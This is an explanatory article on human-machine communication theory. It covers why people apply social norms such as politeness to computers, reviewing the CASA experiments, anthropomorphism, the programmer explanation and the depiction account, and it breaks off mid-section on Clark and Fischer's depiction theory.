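# Human-Machine Communication Theory: Why People Apply Human Communication Norms to Machines, and What the Line Between Human and Machine Predicts

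## The puzzle and the basic terms

Human-machine communication (HMC) is the exchange of messages and the making of meaning between a person and a machine that acts as a partner, not only as a channel. The term also names the young branch of communication research that studies these exchanges with chatbots, voice assistants and social robots. Much of the field's theory tries to explain why people often speak to machines by the rules they follow with each other, even though they know they are speaking to a machine.

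*How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) reproduces a message of this kind to a chatbot. The user begins, "Great work thank you, great length!" and then asks that the text stop leading into future topics. The user softens this complaint by calling it "one reminder" and adding a "please".

Between colleagues, such courtesy would need no explanation. Linguists who follow Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson use "face" to mean the public image that each person wants others to respect. Criticism threatens it, so a speaker who hopes to keep working with someone softens the criticism with thanks and hedges. A chatbot has no face to lose, as *How To Do Things With Prompts* points out, and it will keep cooperating after a bare "don't do that". Courtesy might still help in another way. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research in which rude prompts lowered the quality of a model's answers, though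 extra politeness did not reliably raise it. But that can hardly explain a "thank you" at the end of a conversation, when no further answer is coming.

The puzzle is the gap between such behaviour and people's own account of it. In the experiments that opened the subject in the 1990s, participants who had just been polite to a computer denied it. The denial is weaker now. YouGov's *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025) surveyed 3,516 US adults, and no answer won a majority. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* also found less than majority support for politeness. Some of these respondents had no occasion to form the habit, since Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 51% of US adults still used no chatbot at all. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, forbade "sustained and needless"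 cruelty toward its models. The rule is stated without a reason and exempts ordinary frustration, according to Unless' *Should you be nice to your AI?* (2026), but it suggests that people no longer agree on what, if anything, a machine is owed.

Surveys report more politeness towards AI than records of real conversations show. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports that 43% of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries regularly say "please" or "thank you". *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) gives a higher figure for Britain. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to label 249,834 conversations from Claude's website. The classifier rated 5.6% of them polite and 81.5% blunt, meaning bare requests with no softening and no acknowledgement of the answer.

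These figures do not measure the same thing. Shao and colleagues counted conversations, not people, so one terse heavy user outweighs several polite occasional ones. Their classifier also gave each conversation a single label, which can miss a lone "thanks". They checked the classifier only lightly, adjusting its instructions until it agreed with human judgement on ten sample conversations for each trait. Even so, the gap between 43% and 5.6% is large, and some of it probably comes from survey respondents overstating how polite they are. A theory therefore has to explain both why people treat machines socially at all and why they don't in most exchanges with a chatbot.

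### Terms

A *social cue* is a feature that people associate with humans, such as language, a voice, a name or turn-taking. A navigation device that speaks its directions has a social cue that a printed arrow lacks.

A *communication norm* is a shared rule about how people ought to speak to one another, such as thanking someone for a favour. A *script* is a remembered sequence of what usually happens in a kind of situation. Anyone who has phoned a dentist expects a greeting, a request, a search for a free date and a goodbye, in that order. Hanging up without thanking the receptionist breaks a norm, but a receptionist who opens with "goodbye" breaks the script, which will confuse the caller more than offend them.

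*Social presence* is the sense of being with another social being. If someone alone in a kitchen feels they have company when the smart speaker starts talking, they are experiencing some social presence, whatever they believe about the speaker.

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits or mental states to something that is not human, as when a driver thinks the car is sulking. It is easy to confuse with social treatment, but either can occur without the other. A person can thank a chatbot out of habit without believing it has feelings, or be rude to it while suspecting that it gets bored. The theory that computers are social actors (CASA) relies on this distinction. It holds that people mindlessly apply social rules to computers that show enough social cues. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon reported politeness and reciprocity toward computers and rejected anthropomorphism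 as the explanation.

An *ontological category* is the basic kind of thing people take something to be, such as human, animal or machine. Autumn Edwards, one of the founders of the field, studied how people group a human, a chimpanzee and a robot when they must put two of them together. People who pair the human with the chimpanzee may be thinking of what is alive, while those who pair the human with the robot may be thinking of what can hold a conversation. When people explain how humans differ from machines, they cite traits like these. A trait that separates one category from another is called an *ontological boundary*.

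A machine can be a *channel* for messages or a *source* of them. A telephone is a channel because it carries one person's words to another. A chatbot that answers a question is the source for the person asking, because it produced the message itself. The same software can play both roles. When a tenant asks a language model to polish a letter to the landlord, the model is part of the channel, and the landlord still hears from the tenant. Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication*, define this case as one in which an intelligent agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. If the tenant then asks the model whether the rent increase is legal, the model is itself a communicator. Lewis and Simon (2022), in *Why Human-Machine Communication Matters for the Study of Artificial Intelligence in Journalism*, use the term "communicative AI" for AI that its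 makers intend for this second role.

What counts as the source also depends on who or what the user thinks they are communicating with. A person who thanks a computer might be thanking the people who wrote its software. That would explain most of the puzzle, since programmers have feelings. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. They gave all participants the same interaction but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If users are already thinking of the programmers when they use a computer, the two groups should behave alike.

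### How the field formed

For most of its history, communication research treated machines only as channels. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA held typed conversations with people in the 1960s (Kim, 2024), but communication scholars kept studying how technology connects people and left the study of machines as conversation partners to engineers and computer scientists. This was partly because they defined communication as something humans do, which ruled out machines as participants.

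In *Human-Machine Communication*, Guzman (2018) describes how that changed. Andrea Guzman was a doctoral student when Apple released the voice assistant Siri in late 2011, and wrote a dissertation on how people conceive of such agents. In May 2015, Guzman, Steve Jones and David Gunkel led a workshop in Puerto Rico for scholars with similar interests, and several dozen came. A full-day conference with 22 papers and posters followed in Japan in June 2016, and the 2018 book grew out of it. Colleagues had at first resisted the idea of machines as communicators. Guzman believes they became less resistant as talking devices spread and they used the devices themselves.

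Guzman and Lewis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Communication*, turned this activity into a research agenda with a functional, a relational and a metaphysical part. The functional part concerns how people make sense of a device as a communicator, such as whether they approach Siri as an assistant or as a search box with a voice. The relational part concerns how people relate to such technologies and how this affects the way they relate to themselves and others. It would include, for example, whether a child who orders a smart speaker about all day does the same to a younger brother. The metaphysical part concerns what happens to the boundaries between human, machine and communication once machines talk. The polite chatbot user raises questions of all three kinds, though the experiments mostly address the first two.

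The field is still small. Riley Richards, Patric Spence and Chad Edwards (2022), writing in its journal, *Human-Machine Communication*, reviewed more than 9,000 articles that communication journals had published between 2011 and 2021. Only a small fraction dealt with the subject, but the number had grown quickly since 2018. Researchers new to the field borrowed their theories, and Fortunati and Edwards (2021), in *Moving Ahead With Human-Machine Communication*, consider CASA the most important of the borrowed frameworks. CASA came with an experimental method in which researchers take a well-established finding about how people treat each other, replace one person with a computer, and test whether the finding still holds.

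### Two study designs

Experiments in this tradition answer two questions, and readers often confuse the answers. Some experiments vary the cues a machine gives and record how people's behaviour changes. Others compare a machine with a human being.

Suppose a restaurant takes bookings by text chat. One version of its software replies, "Table for two, 19:00. Confirmed." Another version has a name, Maya, and writes, "I found you a lovely table for two at seven!" Every customer knows that software is answering, and the restaurant assigns the versions at random. If 10% of customers thank the plain version and 30% thank Maya, the name and the chatty wording must have caused the extra thanks. Thanking is a social response, so the restaurant has shown that customers respond socially to software with the right cues.

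It has not shown that they treat Maya like a person. To show that, it needs a third group of customers who know that a human clerk is typing and who receive exactly Maya's words. The table gives two possible results of the full experiment.

| Who answers the customer | Customers who say thanks, outcome A | Customers who say thanks, outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain software | 10% | 10% |
| Maya, known to be software | 30% | 30% |
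| A human clerk typing Maya's words | 30% | 80% |

In outcome A, customers treat Maya as they treat the clerk. In outcome B, they thank Maya less than half as often as the clerk. The first two rows are the same in both outcomes, so a researcher who had tested only the two kinds of software could not tell which outcome was true. If outcome B were true, a researcher who had tested only Maya and the clerk might decide that customers do not respond socially to software, although Maya's cues had tripled the rate of thanks compared with the plain software.

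The clerk has to type Maya's words because otherwise a difference in thanks might arise from the clerk being funnier or quicker. A study that holds behaviour constant this way is a performance-matched comparison. The most tightly controlled version uses one machine throughout and changes only the partner label, which is whether participants are told their partner is a human or a machine.

In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz combined both designs in one experiment. They asked 130 students to imagine a plane crash in the desert, rank twelve salvaged items by their value for survival, and discuss each item in writing with a partner. A computer supplied every reply from a script. They told some students that the partner was a computer program and others that it was a student in the room next door. They also varied a cue, the partner's tone. In the assertive script,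 the partner ordered the student to put the flashlight higher, while in the deferential one it asked, "Do you think the flashlight should maybe be rated higher?"

Students who believed they had a human partner made an average of 11.9 remarks that bore on the relationship, such as compliments, advice, personal disclosures and gibes, compared with 2.8 for students told their partner was a computer. Both groups noticed the assertive tone about equally, but only students who thought they were writing to a person answered it with more advice and commands of their own. If Shechtman and Horowitz had used only the computer label, they would have found no significant effect of tone on these remarks and might have concluded that people do not push back against an assertive partner.

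The ratio of four to one is probably somewhat too high, because the measure favoured the features most likely to differ. Two coders who did not know the labels first guessed from each transcript whether the student had been addressing a human or a computer, and were right 78.7% of the time. They then listed what had guided their guesses, and the categories for the count came from that list. It is also unclear whether the 2.8 remarks that the supposed computer received were a weak social response or simply come with writing full sentences to anything that replies. The experiment had no equivalent of the plain booking software, and the paper leaves the question open.

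Human and machine partners are harder to match closely outside text chat. In *Do We Mitigate Face Threatening Acts* (Coelho, 2026), German speakers assembled an IKEA shelf with either a human partner or a robotic arm that supposedly understood speech. People gave the arm more direct orders, but also made more stock polite requests such as "could you". They asked the human for more information and softened their words in subtler ways. Because a robotic arm and a person differ in many ways besides one being a machine, the study can't show which difference caused these results. The results do suggest that a single scale from "less polite" to "more polite" may be too coarse.

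*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on politeness with 1,684 participants. According to the summary in *Talking Past the Machine*, politeness toward AI declines over the course of an interaction, and faster than politeness between humans. A comparison that stops after the first few messages could therefore miss much of the difference. *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots* (Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes the findings on politeness to robots as contradictory. Some of the contradiction may arise because some studies compared one machine with another, while others compared a machine with a person.

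## The claim that computers are treated as social actors

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication professors at Stanford University, began with separate lines of research, one on how viewers respond to television and film and the other on how users respond to computers. They combined the two in a single project, as Dourish recounts in a review of *The Media Equation*, and came to think that viewers and computer users respond in the same way.

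In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded that "media equal real life", meaning that people respond to media as they respond to real people and places. They offered 35 studies in support, many of which have nothing to do with conversation. For example, a shape that moves toward the viewer on a screen activates the brain much as a real approaching object would. CASA is the narrower part of the claim, about computers as partners, and human-machine communication researchers adopted that part.

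In a 1992 seminar talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass described the effect as anthropomorphism among experienced computer users, and the word also appeared in the title of a 1993 conference paper, *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*. By 1996, however, Reeves and Nass called anthropomorphism rare and denied that it was the basis of their results. Later researchers usually trace CASA to a paper with the same title as the talk, which Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber presented in Boston in 1994.

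### Putting a computer in a person's place

Reeves and Nass describe the CASA method as taking the rule stated in a published study, crossing out one of the people, and writing "computer" instead. If the rule is that people like those who flatter them, the prediction is that people will like computers that flatter them. The researcher makes the same substitution in the study's procedure to design the experiment, so a human tutor who praised students becomes a computer tutor. The measures and statistical standards stay the same.

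The method let the Stanford group draw predictions from a century of psychology. It also did not depend on asking people why they behave as they do. Reeves and Nass thought interviews and surveys were useless for studying social responses to media, because people are unaware of these responses and so cannot report them.

But the experiments have no human partner for comparison, like the clerk in the restaurant example. The human results come from other researchers' studies, done years earlier with different participants and often a different task. If the new result matches the old one, people follow the same rule with computers as with each other, but they may follow it much more weakly with computers. The gap that Shechtman and Horowitz found between supposed human and computer partners counts against reading "equal" in the media equation literally, though it doesn't refute the Stanford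 experiments.

### The politeness experiment

Reeves and Nass introduce a rule of politeness with the example of Ed Koch, a three-term mayor of New York who liked to ask people, "How am I doing?" Most people would tell Koch that he was doing well, but might give a harsher answer to a pollster that evening. The answers to Koch would also vary less, because polite answers are more alike than honest ones. If the same rule applies to computers, people should rate a computer's performance higher, and their ratings should vary less, when that computer asks for the rating than when a different computer does.

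Reeves and Nass tested this with 22 people, individually, in a laboratory. All used computers daily and many wrote programs, so they were unlikely to believe that a computer has feelings. Each used a NeXT computer with a black-and-white monitor. It displayed only text and buttons, and had no voice.

The computer first taught participants twenty facts about Americans, including a poll finding that 30% of teenagers kiss on the first date. After each fact, participants clicked to show how much they had already known about it. The experimenters had told them that the computer would choose further facts based on their answers, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order. The computer then gave a test, marked it, and displayed a message saying that the computer had done a great job.

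The experimenters then split the participants into two groups for the evaluation. Half stayed at the computer that had just taught them and rated it on that same machine. The other half crossed the room and answered the same questions about the first computer on a second one. Both groups rated how well each of 22 adjectives, such as "accurate", "competent" and "friendly", described the session.

The people who stayed gave higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less. Both differences were statistically significant. When the experimenters explained their prediction, every participant denied having been polite to a computer and said they never would be.

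Higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the adjectives are not independent tests. A participant who enjoyed the session would probably rate the computer higher on nearly all of them. The count also doesn't show how much higher the ratings were. With about eleven people in each group, a few unusually generous participants could have affected the result substantially.

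Two follow-up studies make it less likely that the result was a fluke. The first replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, in case that computer's position in the room had lowered the ratings. People again rated the tutoring computer more favourably, and more uniformly, when they answered on that same computer. In the second study, the computer taught in a recorded human voice. Some participants then gave their evaluation to the same voice on the same computer, others to a different voice on a different computer, and a third group on paper. The pattern held, but the voice did not make people any more polite than text had. In the journal version, *Are people polite to computers?* (1999), Nass and colleagues report 30 participants in a text study with all three conditions and 30 more in a voice study, only about ten per condition. All of this work came from one research group.

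One objection is that participants guessed the purpose of the study and tried to oblige the experimenters. Reeves and Nass reply that none of them connected the study with politeness or with the number of computers. Another objection is that the behaviour is like shouting at a quarterback on television. They reply that such shouting is over in a second, whereas participants judged a whole session in their own time.

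A harder objection is that participants were being polite to the programmer. When Reeves and Nass asked, nobody reported having thought of the programmer. That proves little by itself, because Reeves and Nass themselves hold that people can't observe what drives these responses. Their better argument is that participants who had used two computers assumed one programmer was behind both, so anyone sparing that programmer's feelings should have been just as polite on the second computer as on the first.

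If Reeves and Nass are right, software that asks users to rate it will collect flattering answers. They advise companies to use paper or another machine to gather opinions of a product.

### Teammates, voices and flattery

Researchers used the same method in a series of experiments on other social rules. Studies of human groups had found that people feel and act like a team when someone labels them as one, and also when they depend on each other for success. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested whether the label or the dependence has the same effect when the teammate is a computer. They gave 56 students the desert survival problem, the ranking task that Shechtman and Horowitz also used.

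The experimenters varied the team label and the students' dependence on the computer separately. Some students were told that they belonged to the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer", while each of the others was told that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Half the students expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half expected to be evaluated on their own work alone.

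Each student ranked the items, exchanged comments on them with the computer, and then ranked them again. The computer based its ranking on the student's, so that the two rankings differed by the same amount for everyone. If a student put an item second, for instance, the computer put it fifth. The computer's comments were the same in all conditions.

The table gives the F statistic for each measure. F compares the differences between groups with the differences among people within a group, and is about 1 when a treatment has no effect.

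| Measure | F for shared evaluation | F for team label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being a team | 12.46 | 0.88 |
| Similarity to the computer | 10.64 | 0.02 |
| Own cooperativeness | 27.90 | 0.02 |
| Openness to influence | 14.34 | 0.02 |
| Quality of the computer's information | 8.62 | 0.96 |
| Friendliness of that information | 4.92 | 0.62 |
| Shift of own ranking toward the computer's | 10.80 | 0.23 |

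Sharing an evaluation with the computer had a significant effect on every measure (middle column). Students who shared one felt more like the computer's teammates and moved their rankings closer to its own. The team label had no significant effect on any measure (right-hand column).

Nass and colleagues concluded that people will readily form a team with a computer, but by the standard of their method, one of the two findings about people failed to transfer. In an earlier study of people, badges and a sign on the door were enough to make participants heed their team more. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label may not work between people either if they know that their results are independent, but the experiment had no human teammates and so could not test this. Later accounts can obscure the result. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, summarise it as showing that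 people rate a computer more favourably if it is labelled a teammate, which is the finding that failed to transfer.

The half that succeeded could also have a less social explanation. A student who will receive the same evaluation as a computer has a practical reason to take the computer's answers seriously. This could explain why these students followed its advice, but not why they found the same sentences friendlier.

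In the experiment on gender stereotypes, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people use computers with voice output. They removed every hint of gender except the voice and tested three stereotypes about men and women, all of which appeared. For example, Gambino and colleagues report that people judged the computer with a female voice to know more about love and relationships, and the one with a male voice to know more about computers. Someone might decide to be courteous to a machine because courtesy takes no effort, but it is hard to see why anyone would decide to stereotype one. The effect may be less durable than the others, since Jones and Zellou, in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, did not find it again with newer voices.

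People enjoy praise from each other even when they haven't earned it. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether this also holds for praise from a computer by giving 41 people one of three kinds of feedback during a joint task. Flattery from the computer pleased people about as much as praise they took to be sincere, and they liked a computer that flattered them better than one that did not. Because the flattery was unrelated to the quality of their work, it should have had no more effect than a random thermometer reading if they were treating the computer purely as an instrument.

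Ratings like these show only what people report on a form. The teammate experiment also measured behaviour, through the change in rankings, and *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) provides another behavioural measure. Users did more and better work, and worked longer, for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different computer. There were also signs of retaliation, as one would expect if people returned good and bad treatment from a computer as they do from a colleague.

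### The argument in steps

Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, complain that CASA came without explicit propositions that researchers could test. Its reasoning is nonetheless fairly easy to reconstruct, mainly from Nass and Moon:

1. The machine shows enough social cues.
2. These cues activate a script for dealing with humans.
3. The person applies the script mindlessly, ignoring the signs that the partner is a machine.
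4. Therefore the person responds socially, whatever they believe about machines.

The politeness experiment illustrates each step. The Wikipedia article *Computers are social actors* lists three cues from Nass and Moon's paper: a computer puts out words, responds to what the user does, and fills a role that people traditionally fill. The tutoring computer did all three. When it asked how it had done, the situation resembled a teacher asking a pupil for feedback, and most adults have a script for that which calls for a kind answer.

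The third premise takes its idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Mindlessness means responding by habit to some cues while ignoring others that would show the response does not fit. For example, a waiter says "enjoy your meal" and the customer answers "you too". The customer does not believe the waiter is about to eat, and would say so if asked, but the words "enjoy your" trigger the usual reply before the customer considers the rest of the situation. According to Nass and Moon, a computer user similarly answers the question on the screen while ignoring the keyboard, the monitor and other obvious signs that nobody is asking.

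This is how CASA accommodates the participants' denials. If habit produces the politeness, it doesn't depend on what participants believe, and they can sincerely deny having been polite because they did not notice themselves doing it. If a false belief produced it, experienced programmers should not be polite to computers, and the theory would have trouble explaining their denials.

The evidence for mindlessness is weaker than the evidence for social responses. It is mostly that participants did not mention politeness, the programmer or make-believe. None of the experiments above tested whether the social response weakened when people were made more attentive. Gambino and colleagues point out that the studies that contradict CASA did not establish whether their participants were acting mindlessly. The studies that support CASA did not establish this either. The conclusion could be true even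 if the third premise is false, because people might have other reasons to treat a machine socially, including some that they are aware of.

### The "old brain"

Reeves and Nass support the third premise with an argument from evolution. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that Homo sapiens has existed, they write, anything that acted socially was a person, and anything that seemed to be approaching really was. The brain could therefore respond to a voice at once, without needing to check whether it belonged to a person. Computers and television arrived too recently for evolution to have changed how the brain responds, so "modern media now engage old brains".

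Reeves and Nass add that, when in doubt, it is safer to assume that something is human. Treating a person as a thing may make an enemy, which is worse than wasting a little courtesy on a thing. They think people are built to err on the safer side.

Their favourite illustration is a story about a US congressional hearing on television violence. The entertainer Shari Lewis brought a hand puppet, Lamb Chop, which gave its opinion. A senator asked, "Miss Lewis, do you agree with Lamb Chop?" None of the senators laughed right away. They knew what a puppet is, but while they were following the discussion it was easier to treat Lamb Chop as another witness.

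People can override the response, as when someone at a frightening film repeats that it's only a movie. Reeves and Nass think that this takes effort, is hard to keep up, and tends to fail when people are tired or busy with something else. If they are right, distracting users should make them more polite to a computer, a prediction that an experimenter could test.

The argument is at best suggestive support for the third premise. It explains why people might have evolved a habit of treating talking things as people, but it is not evidence that they did. It also oversimplifies the past, since people lived with dogs and told stories with masks and dolls long before computers existed.

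A more serious problem is that learning would explain the experiments equally well. Reeves and Nass themselves call politeness a centrepiece of childhood socialisation. An adult who has spent decades answering only people will have strong habits of reply, whether or not evolution contributed to them. People certainly learn the script for giving a teacher feedback, so evolution could at most explain why a computer triggers it.

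The two explanations have different implications for the future. If social responses come from an old brain, a few decades of using computers should not change them. Reeves and Nass drew this conclusion from their expert participants, who were as polite as predicted. If the responses are learned habits, people who grow up with computers might acquire different ones.

### Which machines the theory covers

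CASA applies only to some devices. Gambino and colleagues find two conditions in the writings of Nass and co-workers. The machine must show enough social cues, and people must perceive it as a source of messages, not merely as a channel. They call a technology that meets both conditions a "media agent". Siri and chatbots qualify, but a stapler with googly eyes does not, because the eyes are a humanlike cue but give no reason to think that the stapler could take part in an exchange.

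The requirement that people perceive the machine as a source is hard to reconcile with some of the evidence that Nass and Moon gathered. In one experiment, people watched identical news segments on television sets with different labels. They thought the segments were better and more informative when the set was labelled "News Television" than when it was labelled "News and Entertainment Television". Nass and Moon compare this to the respect that people give to specialists. But a television set is a channel for news that journalists make, and it doesn't respond to viewers. Either people can treat a channel as a social actor, or the label worked in some simpler way, perhaps by leading viewers to expect better news. The media equation can account for the result because it covers media of all kinds, but it is doubtful whether CASA can.

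### How many cues are enough?

The first condition is the weaker of the two. Nass and Moon write that the object must have "enough cues to lead the person to categorize it as worthy of social responses". They don't say how many cues are enough, which ones are required, or how to tell in advance whether a given machine has enough. The only evidence that a machine has enough cues is that people respond to it socially, which is what the theory was supposed to predict.

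CASA predicts very little if its defenders can explain away every null result by saying that the machine needed another social cue. Suppose a museum's ticket machine prints "Thank you for visiting!" and visitors walk off without a word. A defender can reply that a printed line is not enough. If the museum then adds a voice and some visitors thank the machine, the result seems to confirm the theory. If they stay silent, the defender can say that the machine also needs a face.

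Nass and colleagues knew they had not identified a threshold, and at the end of the teammate study they proposed trying the method on less sophisticated technologies to find the minimum that evokes a social response. Gambino and colleagues doubt that a general minimum exists, because perceptions vary between people and situations. A few shapes that resemble a face may draw a social response from a baby but not from an adult. Their view is plausible, but it makes the threshold depend on the user rather than the machine. Researchers would then have to measure whether each user sees the machine as a possible partner, and do so separately from the social response itself, or the explanation would still be circular.

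Lombard and Xu try to repair the theory by dividing the cues into primary and secondary. Any one primary cue, such as a face, eye gaze, gestures or a human-sounding voice, is sufficient to evoke a social response. Secondary cues, which include language, movement and a machine-sounding voice, are neither sufficient nor necessary. This improves the theory because it gives critics a claim they can refute. A machine with a human-sounding voice that evoked no social response would be evidence against it.

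This sorting of cues also has problems. If a face is sufficient by itself, the stapler with googly eyes should qualify, but Gambino and colleagues use it as their example of a device that does not. Language is classed as only a secondary cue, yet the first politeness experiment used only text on a screen. Lombard and Xu can answer that the tutoring computer was also interactive, and they hold that interactivity should be sufficient on its own. But Nass and Moon's example of interactivity was a computer that responds when someone presses a button, and by that standard a lift would also qualify.

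The Stanford researchers repeatedly stressed how few cues were needed, which suggests a stricter way to read the condition. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a minimal set of cues to give computers dominant or submissive personalities, and report that their 48 participants responded to the computers as they would to similar people. Reeves and Nass wrote that even a computer that "looks like it came from NASA control" was close enough to human. If so, the NeXT computer, with its plain text and buttons, meets the threshold, and any machine with at least the same cues should also evoke social responses. On this reading, CASA can fail a test. If a researcher repeats the politeness experiment on an ordinary desktop computer and finds no politeness, "too few cues" cannot explain the result.

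## Other explanations of the same behaviour

A hotel check-in screen named Robin issues a guest a key card and displays "Sleep well!" The guest says, "Thanks, Robin." According to CASA, the guest is answering out of habit. But the guest may also feel that Robin is friendly, be thanking whoever wrote the greeting, or be playing along, as people do with a puppet. Another guest might say nothing and wonder what sort of thing Robin is.

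People may say "thank you" to a machine out of habit, friendliness, gratitude to the writer or make-believe, so counting thanks can't show which explanation is right. Researchers have to find a situation in which habit would produce a different result from a rival explanation.

### Anthropomorphism

Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation, by which they meant a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics". This was easy to reject, because hardly any adult believes this of a screen of text. Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, ask whether anthropomorphism has to be conscious.

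Researchers now distinguish two forms of anthropomorphism. In mindful anthropomorphism, people conclude by reasoning that a machine has human traits, as when the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner sees it avoid the hall for a week and decides that it dislikes the rug. In mindless anthropomorphism, people attribute such traits without reflection and may deny having done so. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies*, give the example of Kim and Sundar's participants, who denied treating an interactive website as humanlike but attributed personal qualities to it.

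Mindless anthropomorphism is close to CASA but adds a step. In Nass and Moon's account, a cue triggers a script directly. In mindless anthropomorphism, the cue first makes the machine seem to have a human quality, such as friendliness, and the person then responds to that quality.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, set out to explain why people anthropomorphise more at some times than at others. They name three factors:

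- *Elicited agent knowledge* is what people know about humans, when something brings it to mind and it seems to apply. People know themselves best, and a robot with a human shape, voice or gestures makes them more likely to draw on that knowledge, as *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* explains.
- *Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand and predict other agents. An office worker whose printer jams at random may start to say that it hates Mondays, because a mood is at least some explanation.
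- *Sociality motivation* is the desire for social contact. It might lead somebody who lives alone to find more company in a smart speaker than a parent of four would.

Effectance and sociality motivation belong to the user rather than the machine, so this theory can be tested against mindlessness by comparing different users of the same machine. Suppose lonely and sociable people use the same smart speaker. The lonely group should thank it more if people thank it because they attribute human traits to it, whereas both groups should thank it about equally often if its voice simply triggers a habit. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, found a similar effect for effectance, with unpredictability increasing anthropomorphism. But that result concerns what people attribute to things, and someone can attribute feelings to a printer without ever saying "please"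 to it.

### Lee's flattery experiments

Lee (2010), in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, tested anthropomorphism and mindlessness as explanations for Fogg and Nass's finding that people like computers that flatter them. If people respond to flattery because they think of the computer as humanlike, flattery from a more humanlike computer should have more effect. If they respond mindlessly, flattery should work best on people who are distracted or who tend not to think analytically. The prediction about distraction also follows from the "old brain" argument, though Reeves and Nass applied that argument to social responses in general.

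In the first experiment, some participants used a computer with a cartoon character and others used one without. The computer either flattered them or made generic comments, and Lee took account of how analytically each participant tended to think. The characters raised overall ratings of the computer but did not make flattery more effective. Less analytical participants were less likely to accept the computer's suggestions when it flattered them, while more analytical participants showed no such tendency.

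Lee's companion experiment, *How speech type and users’ cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), used voices instead of faces. Participants played a trivia game with a computer that spoke in recorded human speech or synthetic speech and gave flattering or generic feedback. Lee also divided them into high and low scorers on analytical thinking and on reliance on intuition. The human voice did not strengthen the effects of flattery either.

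These results count against the idea that people respond to flattery because a computer looks or sounds human. A defender of anthropomorphism can reply that words alone may already bring knowledge about humans to mind, so that a face or a voice adds little. The cartoon characters did have a social effect. They lowered the self-confidence of the less analytical participants, which Lee compares to the effect of having other people around.

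The second experiment tested distraction. Participants found the flattering computer more socially attractive than the one that made generic comments, but they also became more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. When they had to do a second task at the same time, the suspicion and the dismissals disappeared. (Xu and colleagues describe the busy participants as the more suspicious ones, which reverses Lee's result.)

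In Lee's experiment, people with attention to spare resisted the machine's flattery and distracted people did not. This fits mindlessness, but people also distrust human flatterers once they think about what the flatterer wants. The attentive participants may have noticed that they were dealing with a machine, or only that they were being flattered. In the second case, they would still have been responding to the machine socially, but with distrust. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no human flatterer for comparison.

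Xu and colleagues analysed the responses of 834 people using multidimensional scaling, which turns judgements of how much things differ into a map that places similar things close together. The maps showed how people thought technologies differed in social presence and trustworthiness, and they concluded that mindlessness explained the responses better than mindfulness did. Their sample is many times larger than those of the Stanford experiments, but a map of impressions is only indirect evidence of what happens when someone answers a machine.

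There is little other evidence on when each form of anthropomorphism occurs. Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, struggled to find any study of robots that shows this, but they cite research in which people found it tiring to keep attributing human traits to a robot and came to treat it as a machine. A reflex should not be tiring, so some anthropomorphism is probably mindful.

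### The programmer behind the machine

Sundar and Nass found evidence against the explanation that people who thank a computer are really thanking its programmers. They told some users that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with a programmer. If the explanation were right, the two groups should have behaved alike, but they responded significantly differently. In a second study, Sundar and Nass replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and again found differences. They concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source.

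The differences that count against the programmer explanation also count against the media equation. Both studies varied only whether the partner was labelled a person or a computer, so the differences show that people do not respond to a computer exactly as they respond to a person.

In a review of *The Media Equation*, Dourish is not convinced that the programmer can be ruled out as the target of people's social responses to computers. A reader annoyed by an article may crumple the newspaper and throw it away without reacting to the newspaper as a social actor. The same could be true of a user who snaps at a program. The experiments by Sundar and Nass don't fully answer this objection. Telling newspaper readers that they were dealing with the journalist would probably change their behaviour, because the journalist would be more vivid to them, but it would not show that they had been angry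 at the paper before.

The studies make it unlikely that users are consciously addressing a programmer, but they don't rule out a vague sense that somebody is responsible for what the machine does. Such a sense explains complaints better than it explains courtesy. A customer may be rude to a ticket machine because of the company that runs it, but few people would thank the machine to please its programmer.

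### Playing along

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people can chat with a robot they know is a machine because they treat it as a depiction of a character. A depiction is a physical thing that represents something by the way it looks, sounds or feels. Michelangelo's *David* is a piece of marble, a statue, and a man preparing to fight Goliath, and a visitor can talk about any of these without confusing them. Similarly, Honda's robot Asimo is a machine made of metal and plastic, a figure that moves like a person, and a character who likes kicking footballs.

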